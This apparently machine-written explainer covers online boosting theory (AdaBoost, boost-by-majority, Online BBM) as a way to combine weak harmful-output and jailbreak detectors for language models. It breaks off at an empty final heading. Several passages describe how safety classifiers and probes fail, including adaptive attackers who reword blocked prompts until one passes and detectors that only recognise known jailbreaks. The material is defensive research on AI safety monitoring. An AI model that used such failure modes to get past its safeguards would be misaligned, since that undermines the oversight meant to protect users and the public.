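# Boosting weak harmful-output detectors against changing attacks: what online boosting guarantees and where it fails

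## What is a weak detector, and what does it mean for inputs to shift?

Boosting is a machine learning method for making one accurate classifier out of many poor ones. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Boosting trains many classifiers that each do only slightly better than a coin toss, weighting the examples differently for each one, and combines their answers in a vote. Online boosting does the same with examples that arrive one at a time, and its theorems put an upper limit on the number of mistakes even when an opponent picks the examples.

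Companies that run large language models have a roughly similar problem. They use classifiers to catch harmful requests and harmful answers, and people who want those answers keep changing how they ask. How much the theorems help depends on how closely this problem fits their assumptions.

### What a detector does and where it sits

A harmful-output detector (from here on, a detector) is a classifier that labels a prompt or a model's output harmful or harmless. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safety training. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, describes a detector as a checkpoint that either allows or blocks. When it blocks, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's answer, so a jailbreak has to get past both the model's own training and the detector.

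Those two layers can differ a great deal in strength. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers one OpenAI model in several safeguard configurations. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one of the test sets. The variants with full production safeguards refused them throughout. (OpenAI later supplied a variant that refused every one of these requests with the classifiers off.)

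A detector can read the prompt before it reaches the model, or the output before it reaches the user. Anthropic's first system of this kind used one classifier for each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor to that system, which has a classifier that reads the output together with the prompt, because an answer may look harmful only when read with the question.

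A detector can also read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A small classifier trained on activations is called a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind builds one. The developers run labelled prompts through the model, record the activations at a layer near the middle, and fit a small classifier that turns them into a score. In use, the system acts whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes while a model generates text, gives an example with a threshold of 0.5. A friendly message about a recipe scored 0.025 and passed. An insult scored 0.991, so the software stopped the model after a single token.

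Developers already combine detectors. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. Kramár and colleagues rely on their probe when its score is very high or very low and consult a full language model in between. With the language model handling about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide. These systems combine two or three fairly good detectors, whereas boosting is meant to combine a larger number of much worse ones.

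### Two error rates

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Measuring them takes one set of examples known to be harmless and another known to be harmful, and each rate depends heavily on which examples are in its set. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, measure false positives on ordinary traffic and on "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They measure false negatives separately on short attacks, long attacks, attacks spread over several turns, known jailbreaks, and jailbreaks that an automated process generated.

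Developers often estimate the false positive rate by counting flags on real traffic. The first system's paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the flag rate to 0.05% on production traffic. A flag rate also includes correct flags, so it approximates the false positive rate only because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless.

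Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items, so either error rate means little without the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested how well a language model with written instructions detects indirect prompt injections, which are commands hidden in material that a model reads. Across four wordings of the instructions, the share of attacks caught ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives.

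Those figures also illustrate what "weak" means. If half the test items are attacks and half are harmless, the detector at the cautious end errs on 89% of one half and 1.4% of the other. That is about 45% overall, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At the other end it errs on about 13%. A paragraph of instructions can therefore determine whether the same underlying model is close to useless or quite good.

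### Weak learners and the vote

In boosting theory, "weak" describes a learning algorithm rather than a finished classifier. A weak learner's predictions are only slightly better than guessing, with an error rate of at most 1/2 − γ, where γ (gamma) is its edge. *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) defines a strong learner as one that can reach any accuracy short of perfection if it gets enough examples.

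The table shows an invented case, in which three detectors label five outputs.

| Output | True label | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmless (wrong) | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | harmless | harmless | harmful (wrong) | harmless | harmless |
| 3 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmless (wrong) | harmful |
| 4 | harmful | harmless (wrong) | harmless (wrong) | harmful | harmless (wrong) |
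| 5 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmful (wrong) | harmless |
| Correct | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Each detector errs on two of the five outputs, or 40%, which is an edge of 0.1 on this tiny set. The majority vote errs only on output 4, where A and B are both wrong. It does better because the detectors mostly err on different outputs. If all three had erred on the same two, voting would not have helped. The detectors have equal error rates but make different kinds of errors. A never flags a harmless output but misses two of the three harmful ones, while B and C each miss one harmful output and wrongly flag one harmless one.

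In a weighted vote, some detectors count for more than others. The system writes each "harmful" as +1 and each "harmless" as −1, multiplies each by its detector's weight, and adds the results. A positive total means "harmful" and a negative total means "harmless". With three detectors, the weights hardly matter because, ties aside, either one detector outweighs the other two combined and decides alone, or the result is the plain majority. With a hundred detectors, different weights can produce many more voting rules.

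The booster is the algorithm that combines the weak learners' votes and decides which examples each learner trains on and how much weight each example gets. The theory therefore requires more than the table shows, because the edge has to hold on the examples the booster selects, not just on an average day's traffic.

### One round at a time

In the older, batch form of boosting, the learner has all its training examples at the start. The online form has no separate training phase. Beygelzimer, Kale and Luo (2015), in *Optimal and Adaptive Algorithms for Online Boosting*, set it out as a game in rounds:

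1. An adversary chooses an input and its true label, and shows the booster only the input.
2. The booster collects a prediction from each weak learner, takes the weighted vote, and announces the result.
3. The environment reveals the true label. If the prediction was wrong, the booster has made one mistake.
4. The booster passes the labelled example to each weak learner with a probability that it computes for that learner. The learners that receive it update themselves, the booster adjusts the voting weights, and the next round begins.

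The theorems concern the total number of mistakes over all the rounds.

In a safety deployment, the company that runs the model would also run the booster and the weak learners. In the theory, "adversary" means whatever produces the inputs, so here it includes everyone who sends a prompt, though most of them mean no harm. If the detector reads outputs, the guarded model also helps produce the inputs, because it writes the text the detector checks.

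Step 3 is difficult in a deployment because nobody normally has the job of providing true labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of jailbreak detection over ten months of 2023, assumes that the defender does not know the true label of any prompt. In practice, a human reviewer or a stronger, slower classifier supplies a substitute label. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation after responding and assigns a priority for human review. On one model, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false positive rate. This result measures agreement with another classifier, whose labels may be good but are not the true labels that the protocol requires.

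Step 4 separates two kinds of detector. A frozen detector does not change after release. An updating detector is a learning algorithm that changes its detector after each labelled example, which is what "weak learner" means in online boosting. A company that retrains its detector every week falls somewhere between the two. The theorems assume updating detectors, so they do not directly apply to an existing product that takes a vote among frozen detectors, whatever the weights.

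### How inputs shift

Distribution shift is a change over time in the mix of inputs a detector receives, and it can happen without an attacker. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and users drift towards longer prompts for good reasons. Shifts caused by attackers can take quite different forms.

Slow drift is the mildest kind of shift. People post jailbreaks on public sites, others upvote and copy the ones that work, and the wording in circulation gradually changes. Piet and colleagues found that the false negative rate of a detector that was not retrained rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, but the drift in their data was slow enough for regular retraining to keep up.

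A sudden new family of attacks is harder to detect because nothing in the training data resembles it. For example, people wrote the jailbreaks in the 2023 collection, and prompts assembled by an optimisation program look very different. Retraining a detector on its own labels fails when an attack is completely novel, so Piet and colleagues built a second method to find such attacks.

An attacker may also react to the detector, rewording a blocked prompt until something passes. Piet and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker either does not know about the detector or does not try to get around it. That is a reasonable way to study drift, but it leaves out real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated threat actors continuously test the company's safeguards and try to circumvent them. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes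 went into production, say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

*Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) defines an oblivious adversary as one that fixes the whole sequence of inputs in advance, and an adaptive adversary as one that chooses each input after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. For example, an attacker who works through a list of last month's jailbreaks is oblivious, while one who rewords after each refusal is adaptive. The terms describe whether the attacker responds to the detector, not how much the inputs change. An oblivious adversary can still switch to a completely new attack family halfway through the sequence, but it cannot use the detector's earlier predictions to decide when to switch.

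The theory's adversary is stronger than a real attacker in one respect, because it picks the true label as well as the input. A real attacker normally picks only the input, and whether that input is harmful depends on what it asks for or contains. Rewording a request for a weapon may fool the detector, but the request is still for a weapon. Piet and colleagues formally assume that the mix of prompts may change over time while the label of any given prompt stays the same. This assumption seems sound as long as the input includes enough context. An output without its prompt may have no settled label, which is a further reason to read the two together. Labels can also change when a company revises its rules about what counts as harmful, but the attacker does not cause that change.

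Most guarantees in machine learning assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, and every form of shift described here breaks that assumption. Online boosting instead makes no assumption about how the examples are generated. Beygelzimer and colleagues define a weak online learner as one that keeps its edge, after an allowance for some extra mistakes, on any sequence of examples, including one chosen by an adaptive adversary. They prove that a booster can combine such learners to make the error rate arbitrarily low. This result applies to shifting attacks only if the weak detectors keep their edge as the attacks change.

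## How can many weak classifiers make one strong one?

Suppose that 101 detectors each label 60% of outputs correctly and that their errors are independent, meaning that one detector's error on an output doesn't change the chance that another is wrong about it. A majority vote is then right about 98% of the time, because it fails only when at least 51 detectors are wrong about the same output, and on average only about 40 are. If the 101 detectors are copies of one another, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Real detectors probably fall between these cases, since they tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

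Boosting assumes that the weak learner keeps its edge over random guessing, γ, however the booster weights the labelled examples. It does not assume that the classifiers' errors are independent. The booster chooses weights that force each new classifier to differ usefully from the earlier ones.

A majority vote over many runs of a weak learner on the same data may not produce a strong classifier. *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting* (Kearns, 1988) gives a small example. A learner builds a rule for recognising positive examples from five yes-or-no features. It starts by requiring all five, drops a requirement whenever a positive example lacks that feature, and stops once the rule accepts slightly more than half of the positives. The correct rule requires only the first feature. But 1% of the positives lack the fifth feature, and nearly every run stops before one of them is drawn. Almost all the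 rules therefore reject that 1%, and so does the majority vote, however many runs there are.

### Schapire's three classifiers

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had asked whether a class of rules that an algorithm can learn weakly is always one that some algorithm can learn strongly. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it is. The proof is a recipe that trains three classifiers:

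1. Train h₁ on examples as they arrive.
2. Train h₂ on a filtered stream in which h₁ is right on half the examples and wrong on the other half.
3. Train h₃ only on examples where h₁ and h₂ disagree.
4. Label new inputs by a majority vote of the three.

If each classifier's error is at most ε on the examples it trained on, the vote's error on the original stream is at most 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε = 0.40, that is 0.352. A majority vote of three classifiers with independent errors at rate ε would have exactly this error, but the errors here need not be independent. The table shows three ways h₂ can have an error of 40% on its filtered stream when h₁ gets 400 of 1,000 outputs wrong.

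| Both wrong | Only h₁ wrong | Only h₂ wrong | h₃ wrong where they disagree | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 240 | 240 | 192 of 480 | 352 |
| 200 | 200 | 180 | 152 of 380 | 352 |
| 320 | 80 | 0 | 32 of 80 | 352 |

The vote's error is 3ε² − 2ε³ however much the errors of h₁ and h₂ overlap. Let z be the share of outputs that both h₁ and h₂ get wrong, and w the share that only h₂ gets wrong. The filtered stream gives half its weight to h₁'s errors and half to its successes, so h₂'s error there is z/(2ε) + w/(2(1 − ε)). Setting this equal to ε gives w = (1 − ε)(2ε − z/ε). The two classifiers disagree on a share w + ε − z of the outputs, and h₃ gets a fraction ε of those wrong. The vote's error is therefore z + ε(w + ε − z). Substituting for w cancels z and leaves 3ε² − 2ε³.

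Both filters are necessary. Without the filter in step 2, h₂ could be a copy of h₁, and the vote would still get 400 outputs wrong. On the filtered stream, a copy of h₁ is right exactly half the time, so it has no edge over random guessing and the weak learner has to find a different classifier.

Step 3 matters because h₃'s vote counts only where the other two disagree. Suppose that, in the middle row of the table, h₃ had trained on ordinary outputs and got 400 of the 1,000 wrong. Those errors could include all 380 disagreements. The vote would then get 580 outputs wrong, more than any of the three classifiers gets wrong alone.

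To reduce the error further, Schapire treats the procedure as a new, slightly better learner and runs it three times, on three filtered streams. Over five levels of this recursion, the error bound falls from 0.40 to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and 0.028. The bound falls slowly when the error is near one half, where each level enlarges the edge by at most half, and quickly once the error is small. Five levels use up to 3⁵ = 243 weak classifiers, some of which train on examples that have passed through five filters. The filters also discard many examples, because an accurate h₁ makes few errors for h₂ to train on. Schapire's procedure estimates the errors as it runs and stops early if h₁ or h₂ is good enough.

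In *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, Freund (1990) replaced the nested votes with a single majority vote and proved that no method can work with fewer classifiers. In the lecture notes *Boosting*, Hsu (2020) shows that the share of training examples this vote gets wrong is at most the probability of getting no more than T/2 heads in T independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + γ. With T = 101 classifiers and an edge of γ = 0.1, this limit is about 2%, the same as for the 101 independent detectors. The booster's classifiers don't have to be independent, as long as each has its edge on the weighted examples it trained on.

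Boost-by-majority, as this method is called, has to know γ and the number of rounds in advance. (Beygelzimer, Kale and Luo later adapted it to the online setting.)

### AdaBoost

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published AdaBoost in 1997. It does not need to know γ, because it measures each classifier's error and adjusts to it. It keeps a fixed set of N labelled examples and changes their weights:

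1. Give every example the weight 1/N.
2. Pass the weighted examples to the weak learner, which returns a classifier.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that this classifier gets wrong. The sum is its weighted error, ε.
4. Give the classifier the vote coefficient a = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is larger for a more accurate classifier and zero for a coin toss.
5. Multiply the weight of each wrongly labelled example by eᵃ and of each correctly labelled one by e⁻ᵃ, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
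6. Repeat from step 2 for as many rounds as desired, then combine the classifiers in a vote weighted by their coefficients.

After step 5, the examples that the latest classifier got wrong carry exactly half the total weight, so returning the same classifier again would give no edge. Schapire's filter for h₂ has the same effect.

The five outputs from the earlier example can serve as a training set. Detector A errs on outputs 1 and 4, B on 2 and 4, and C on 3 and 5. The weak learner returns whichever of the three has the lowest weighted error, breaking ties alphabetically.

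| Output | Starting weight | Round 1: A | New weight | Round 2: C | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | wrong | 0.250 | right | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.200 | right | 0.167 | right | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.200 | right | 0.167 | wrong | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.200 | wrong | 0.250 | right | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.200 | right | 0.167 | wrong | 0.250 |

In round 1 all three detectors have an error of 0.4, and the learner returns A, with a coefficient of 0.203. After reweighting, A's error is 0.5, B's is 0.417 and C's is 0.333, so the learner returns C, with a coefficient of 0.347. C outweighs A and decides every case alone, so the vote still gets two outputs wrong. In round 3 the learner returns B, with an error of 0.313 and a coefficient of 0.394. Now no detector outweighs the other two combined, and the vote gets only output 4 wrong.

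The share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(ε(1 − ε)). Without the rescaling in step 5, an example's weight is 1/N multiplied by eᵃ for every classifier that got it wrong and by e⁻ᵃ for every one that got it right, where a is that classifier's coefficient. If the final vote is wrong, the coefficients on the wrong side add up to at least as much as those on the right side, so the example's weight is at least 1/N. The share of examples the vote gets wrong therefore cannot exceed the total weight. That total starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by (1 − ε)e⁻ᵃ + εeᵃ. The coefficient in step 4 minimizes this factor, making it 2√(ε(1 − ε)).

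After two rounds on the five outputs, the bound is 0.92, while the actual error is 0.40. The bound is useless for short runs with small edges, but it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If every classifier has an edge of at least γ, the bound after T rounds is (1 − 4γ²)^(T/2). With an edge of 0.1, this gives 13% after 101 rounds, compared with 2% for boost-by-majority. AdaBoost's bound takes 192 rounds to fall below 2%. With 1,000 training examples, 339 rounds bring the bound below one in a thousand, so the vote labels all of them correctly. Halving the edge to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed, to 1,375.

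### An edge on every weighting is a vote with a margin

More rounds would not fix the error on output 4. C must outweigh A and B combined to get output 4 right, but A and B combined must outweigh C to get output 3 right, so no weighted vote of these three detectors labels all five outputs correctly.

None of the detectors has an edge when outputs 3 and 4 each carry half the weight. Each detector gets exactly one of the two wrong, so its error is 50%. The weak learner had an edge of 0.1 on the original weights, but it does not have an edge on every weighting.

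For a finite set of classifiers and a finite set of labelled examples, the following two conditions are equivalent:

- For every weighting of the examples, some classifier has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ.
- There is a weighted vote in which the correct label gets at least 1/2 + γ of the vote on every example.

The margin on an example is the correct label's share of the vote minus the wrong label's share. The vote in the second condition therefore has a margin of at least 2γ on every example.

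A simple averaging argument shows that the vote implies the edge. If the correct label gets at least 1/2 + γ of the vote on every example, then for any weighting of the examples, the classifiers' average accuracy, weighted by their shares of the vote, is at least 1/2 + γ. At least one classifier must be as good as the average, so its accuracy on that weighting is also at least 1/2 + γ.

The other direction uses a game. The booster picks a weighting p of the examples, the weak learner picks a classifier h, and the learner's payoff is the weight of the examples that h gets right minus the weight of those it gets wrong. If some classifier has an edge of γ on every weighting, the learner can always get at least 2γ when it moves second. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in such a game the order of play makes no difference, provided that the players may mix their choices:

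min over p of max over h = max over w of min over examples

Here w is a mixture of classifiers, which is the same as a weighted vote. The left side is at least 2γ, so the right side is too. Therefore, some weighted vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every example.

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) proved the minimax theorem by having the players repeat such a game, and the same method gives a boosting algorithm. In each round, the booster weights the examples and the learner returns a classifier whose weighted accuracy is at least 1/2 + γ. The booster then lowers the weights of the examples the classifier got right. It counts the weighted accuracy as its loss, so its average loss over T rounds is at least 1/2 + γ.

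A booster that put all its weight on one example in every round would have an average loss equal to the share of the T classifiers that get that example right. With a suitable update rule, the real booster's average loss exceeds the smallest such share by at most Δ = √(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T, where n is the number of examples. This excess is the booster's average regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best fixed choice in hindsight. So for every example, at least a fraction 1/2 + γ − Δ of the classifiers are right. Once T is large enough to make Δ smaller than γ, a plain majority vote labels all the examples correctly. As T grows further, the guaranteed margin approaches 2γ.

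Adding a fourth detector, D, to the five-output example makes both conditions true. D errs on outputs 1 and 2, so its error is also 40%. If C has a weight of 0.4 and A, B and D have 0.2 each, the detectors that are wrong on any given output hold exactly 0.4 of the vote, so the vote is right on all five outputs with a margin of 0.2. Therefore, for every possible weighting of the outputs, at least one of the four detectors has an edge of 0.1 or more. D is no more accurate than the others, but it is the only one that is right on both outputs 3 and 4.

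The equivalence also holds for frozen detectors, because it concerns a fixed set of classifiers, none of which has to learn. A company with a list of detectors and a labelled test set could use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the vote with the largest margin. If that margin is zero or negative, then under some weighting of the test set no detector has an edge over random guessing.

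### What the batch theorems need

AdaBoost's bound applies to the training examples. Extending it to new inputs requires that the training examples and new inputs come independently from the same distribution. Schapire's theorem also assumes a fixed distribution. Hsu presents a theorem that, under this assumption, limits the error on new inputs to at most the share of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus a term of order √(ln n · ln |H| / (θ²n)) and a small allowance for an unlucky sample. Here n is the number of training examples and |H| is the number of available classifiers. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, which fits practitioners' observation that AdaBoost's error on new data often kept falling after its training error had reached zero.

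Later work studies how few training examples a booster needs. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) proves that, with some weak learners, AdaBoost needs more examples than the minimum by at least a logarithmic factor. *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* had already given a method that reaches the minimum, up to a constant, but it trains on many overlapping subsamples, roughly 57,000 for a million examples. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen (2024), in *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning*, also reach it by splitting the data into five parts, running AdaBoost on each and taking a majority vote. None of these results help if future attacks come from a different distribution. Schapire's paper bounds the mistakes on examples that arrive one at a time, but it still assumes they come from a fixed distribution.

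Schapire's model assumes that every example is labelled correctly. A wrong label is especially harmful in AdaBoost, because good classifiers keep disagreeing with it and the booster keeps raising the example's weight, which pushes the weak learner to reproduce the reviewer's mistake. When the weighted error is 0.40, each disagreement multiplies the example's share of the weight by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. One mislabelled output among 1,000 starts with 0.1% of the weight and would have almost 9% after twenty such rounds.

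**The weak learner needs an edge on every distribution the booster constructs.** AdaBoost needs an edge only on the weightings it produces, but nobody knows in advance which those will be, and they increasingly favour the hard examples. Kearns showed that an edge on one distribution can be useless for boosting. His example uses a class of rules built on a number-theory problem that cryptographers assume is intractable. One easily recognised input makes up 1% of the positive examples, and another makes up 1% of the negatives. An algorithm that labels those two correctly and guesses at random on everything else is right 50.5% of the time, which gives it an edge. That edge disappears once the booster filters out the two easy inputs, so no booster can turn the algorithm into an accurate classifier without breaking the cryptographic assumption.

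A detector that recognises a few famous jailbreaks and guesses on everything else has the same problem. It beats a coin toss on any test set that includes those jailbreaks, but boosting cannot improve it. Similarly, if every detector misjudges the same input, the booster can put all the weight on that input, and then no detector beats a coin toss.

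## What does online boosting guarantee when an adversary chooses every example?

AdaBoost needs the whole training set to weight its examples properly. On a stream of prompts, most examples have not arrived yet, and an adversary may still be choosing them.

### Weighting an example before the next one arrives

Chen, Lin and Lu (2012), in *An Online Boosting Algorithm with Theoretical Justifications*, worked out how boosting has to change when examples arrive one at a time. A batch booster trains its classifiers one after another on the same data. An online booster sees each example once, so it runs N copies of the weak learner in parallel. Before the next example arrives, it has to decide how much the current one should count for each copy and update them all. It also has to choose N in advance, whereas a batch booster can stop as soon as a new classifier shows no edge.

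Under some weightings, an online learner can't do better than random guessing. Suppose the booster gives the first example a weight of 1 and every later example a weight of 0. A batch learner can read the first example's label and return a classifier that gets it right, but an online learner has to predict before it sees the label, so it can only guess. Chen and colleagues therefore require an edge over random guessing only on smooth weightings, where no example holds much of the total weight. Each weight must lie between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to at least c/γ², where c is a constant.

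That threshold comes from a regret bound. A learner's advantage is the share of the weight it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, which is twice its edge. Chen and colleagues consider a standard online method for linear rules. If the total weight is W, the method's advantage is at most √(c/W) below that of the best fixed rule. This gap is at most γ once W reaches c/γ². At that point, if the best fixed rule has an advantage of 3γ, the method has an advantage of at least 2γ, which is an edge of at least γ.

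Their algorithm, OSBoost, keeps its weights smooth by capping them. The next learner's weight for an example is the smaller of 1 and (1 − γ)^(z/2), where z is the number of earlier learners that were right about the example minus the number that were wrong, less a small allowance for each learner. With γ = 0.1, an example that the first ten learners all get right still has a weight of 0.61 for the eleventh learner. An example that the majority gets wrong always has a weight of 1, so once the total weight falls below εT, the majority is wrong on fewer than εT of the T examples.

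Chen and colleagues proved that about 1/(εγ²) learners with edge γ are enough for an error rate of order ε. For an edge of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that is 10,000 learners, ignoring constant factors.

### What each weak learner has to achieve

Beygelzimer and colleagues replaced the requirement about weights with one about plain mistakes. A weak online learner has edge γ and excess loss S if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it makes at most

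(1/2 − γ)T + S

mistakes on any sequence of T examples, even one chosen by an adaptive adversary. T counts the examples the learner has received, and the same γ and S must work for every T. The small probability δ allows for bad luck, since most online learners make random choices.

The limit on mistakes includes the excess loss S because no learner can predict well before it has seen some examples. With γ = 0.1 and S = 50, a learner may get its first 83 examples all wrong. After 500 examples the limit is 250 mistakes, which is no better than a coin toss, and after 5,000 it is 2,050, or 41%. The limit falls below half of the examples only after S/γ examples.

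Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a learner can be built from a set of rules and an online algorithm with low regret against the best of them. The set must be rich enough that, for any collection of the examples, some rule errs on at most a fraction 1/2 − 2γ of them. The resulting learner has an edge of γ, half the rules' edge, because the other half offsets the mistakes made while learning which rule to follow. Its excess loss S is the largest value of R(T) − γT, where R(T) is the regret after T examples. For 1,000 rules, *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* gives a regret bound of √(2T ln 1000) for a standard method, so S is about 35 when γ = 0.1.

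The first property is demanding because, by the equivalence between edges and margins, it implies that some fixed weighted vote of the rules labels every example correctly. An adversary that set the labels by tossing a coin would defeat any learner, so *Online Multiclass Boosting* (Jung, Goetz and Tewari, 2017) treats the condition as a property of the learner and the adversary together.

### Online boost-by-majority

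Online BBM, the main algorithm of Beygelzimer and colleagues, adapts Freund's boost-by-majority to a stream. *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting* (Luo and Schapire, 2014) describes the underlying idea as a game with chips on a line. Each example is a chip that starts at zero and moves one step right for each correct vote and one step left for each wrong vote. If it ends at zero or further left, the majority vote counts as wrong.

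In batch boosting, every chip moves once per round, whereas online each chip makes all N of its moves before the next one appears. Boost-by-majority can run online because a chip's weight depends only on its own position and the number of moves it has left.

For each example, the algorithm does the following:

1. The booster collects a vote from each of the N learners, announces the majority, and receives the true label.
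2. It sets a running score s to 0 and goes through the learners in order. When it reaches learner i, s is the number of earlier learners that were right minus the number that were wrong.
3. It treats the N − i learners after learner i as biased coins that land heads, meaning a correct vote, with probability 1/2 + γ/2. The potential Φᵢ(s) is the probability that a chip at position s, with those N − i moves left, ends at zero or below. This happens if at most (N − i − s)/2 of the coins land heads.
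4. It gives the example the weight w = ½[Φᵢ(s − 1) − Φᵢ(s + 1)] for learner i. This is half the difference between the chance of a final mistake if learner i is wrong and the chance if learner i is right.
5. It passes the example to learner i with a probability equal to w divided by the largest weight that learner could receive.
6. It adds 1 to s if learner i was right, subtracts 1 if it was wrong, and moves on to the next learner.

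The weight in step 4 is also half the probability that learner i's vote decides the majority. The table shows this calculation for five learners and an edge of 0.1. Every learner except the fourth is right about output P, only the first and fourth are right about Q, and none is right about R. Each "chance" is the probability that the learner trains on that output.

| Learner | P: score before | P: chance | Q: score before | Q: chance | R: score before | R: chance |
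|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 82% | 1 | 82% | −1 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 41% | 0 | 100% | −2 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | −1 | 100% | −3 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 0 | 100% | −4 | 0% |

If the first three of five learners classify output P correctly, the majority is settled, so the last two do not train on it. The vote on output Q is tied after four learners, so the last learner is certain to receive it. Once three learners have misclassified output R, the majority will be wrong, and the booster stops training learners on it. AdaBoost would keep raising R's weight, even if a reviewer had mislabelled it.

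As in the batch version, the learners have equal votes and the booster has to know γ in advance. (AdaBoost.OL, a second algorithm from the same paper, does not need γ.)

### The mistake bound

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, if the weak learners meet their condition, then with high probability Online BBM makes at most

exp(−Nγ²/2)·T + Õ(√N(S + 1/γ))

mistakes on T examples. The first term is a share of all the examples, and it shrinks exponentially as N grows. The second term is a startup cost that does not grow in proportion to T. The symbol Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors.

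The proof tracks the potential, added up over all the examples. Write z = +1 if learner i is right about an example and z = −1 if it is wrong. The weight in step 4 is chosen so that, in both cases,

Φᵢ(s + z) + w(z − γ) = Φᵢ₋₁(s).

Over all T examples, learner i does not raise the total potential if the wz terms sum to at least γ times the total weight. The weak-learning condition guarantees that the sum falls short of this by at most S̃ times the largest weight learner i receives, where S̃ is 2S plus a term of order 1/γ, ignoring logarithms.

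The total potential therefore starts at T·Φ₀(0) and rises by at most S̃ times the largest weight at each learner. After the last learner, an example's potential is 1 if the majority was wrong and 0 if it was right, so the total is the number of mistakes:

mistakes ≤ T·Φ₀(0) + S̃ × (the sum of the N largest weights)

Φ₀(0) is the probability that N coins produce no more than N/2 heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is at most exp(−Nγ²/2). Each weight is half the probability of getting one exact number of heads in N − i tosses, so it is at most of order 1/√(N − i). The sum of the largest weights over all the learners is of order √N, which gives the second term.

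The weights in Online BBM never exceed 1/2, but AdaBoost's exponential weights would make this second term too large for the bound to be useful. In the exponential version of the potential that Hsu derives, with the same coins, an edge of 0.1 makes an example's weight grow by about 10% for every net wrong vote. If 920 learners in a row got an example wrong, its weight for the next learner would be about 10³⁹, and the bound would multiply S̃ by that number.

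An enormous weight on one example would also cause a practical problem. The chance of passing on an example is its weight divided by the largest weight, so the learner would hardly ever train on any other example. Jung and colleagues point out that a booster that depends on so few examples is easier for an adversary to manipulate.

### How many learners it takes

The first term of the bound falls to εT when N = (2/γ²) ln(1/ε). For an edge of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this gives about 921 learners. Halving the edge to 0.05 quadruples the number to about 3,700, while lowering the error rate to 0.1% at the original edge raises it only to about 1,380. In a deployment, every output would need a prediction from every learner, which might be practical with probes but hardly with full language models.

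Batch boost-by-majority needs only about 135 classifiers for the same 1% with an edge of 0.1. The online number is higher for two reasons. First, each online learner trains on a random sample of the examples, and the proof halves the edge to account for the difference between the sample and the full sequence. The coins in step 3 therefore land heads 55% of the time, compared with 60% in the batch bound. Second, the exponential formula overestimates the number needed, and calculating the coin probabilities exactly reduces 921 to about 540.

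Some learning algorithms can use an example's weight directly, so the booster does not have to sample. Jung and colleagues assume such learners. With two labels, the first term of their bound is exp(−2Nγ²)·T, which falls to 1% of T with 231 learners, or about 135 if the coin probabilities are exact. Their analysis also allows more than two labels, which would suit a detector that must classify the type of harm. With k labels, the first term grows by a factor of k − 1 and the second by a factor of up to k^(5/2).

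Their version also lets us calculate the second term without hidden factors. For 135 learners with an edge of 0.1, the sum of the largest weights is about 9, and the total comes to 0.01T + 18S. If S is 50, the booster makes at most about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 outputs and 10,900 in a million. The 18S term contributes 900 to each of these limits because it doesn't grow with the length of the stream.

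If N can grow with the logarithm of T, setting ε = 1/T keeps the first term at one mistake. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* applies this to sets of rules that an algorithm can learn without depending much on any one training example. If some rule in the set labels every example correctly, there is a weak learner with an edge of 1/8, and the boosted learner's expected mistakes grow only in proportion to ln T. With that edge, the formula gives about 1,770 weak learners for a million examples.

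### What no booster can improve

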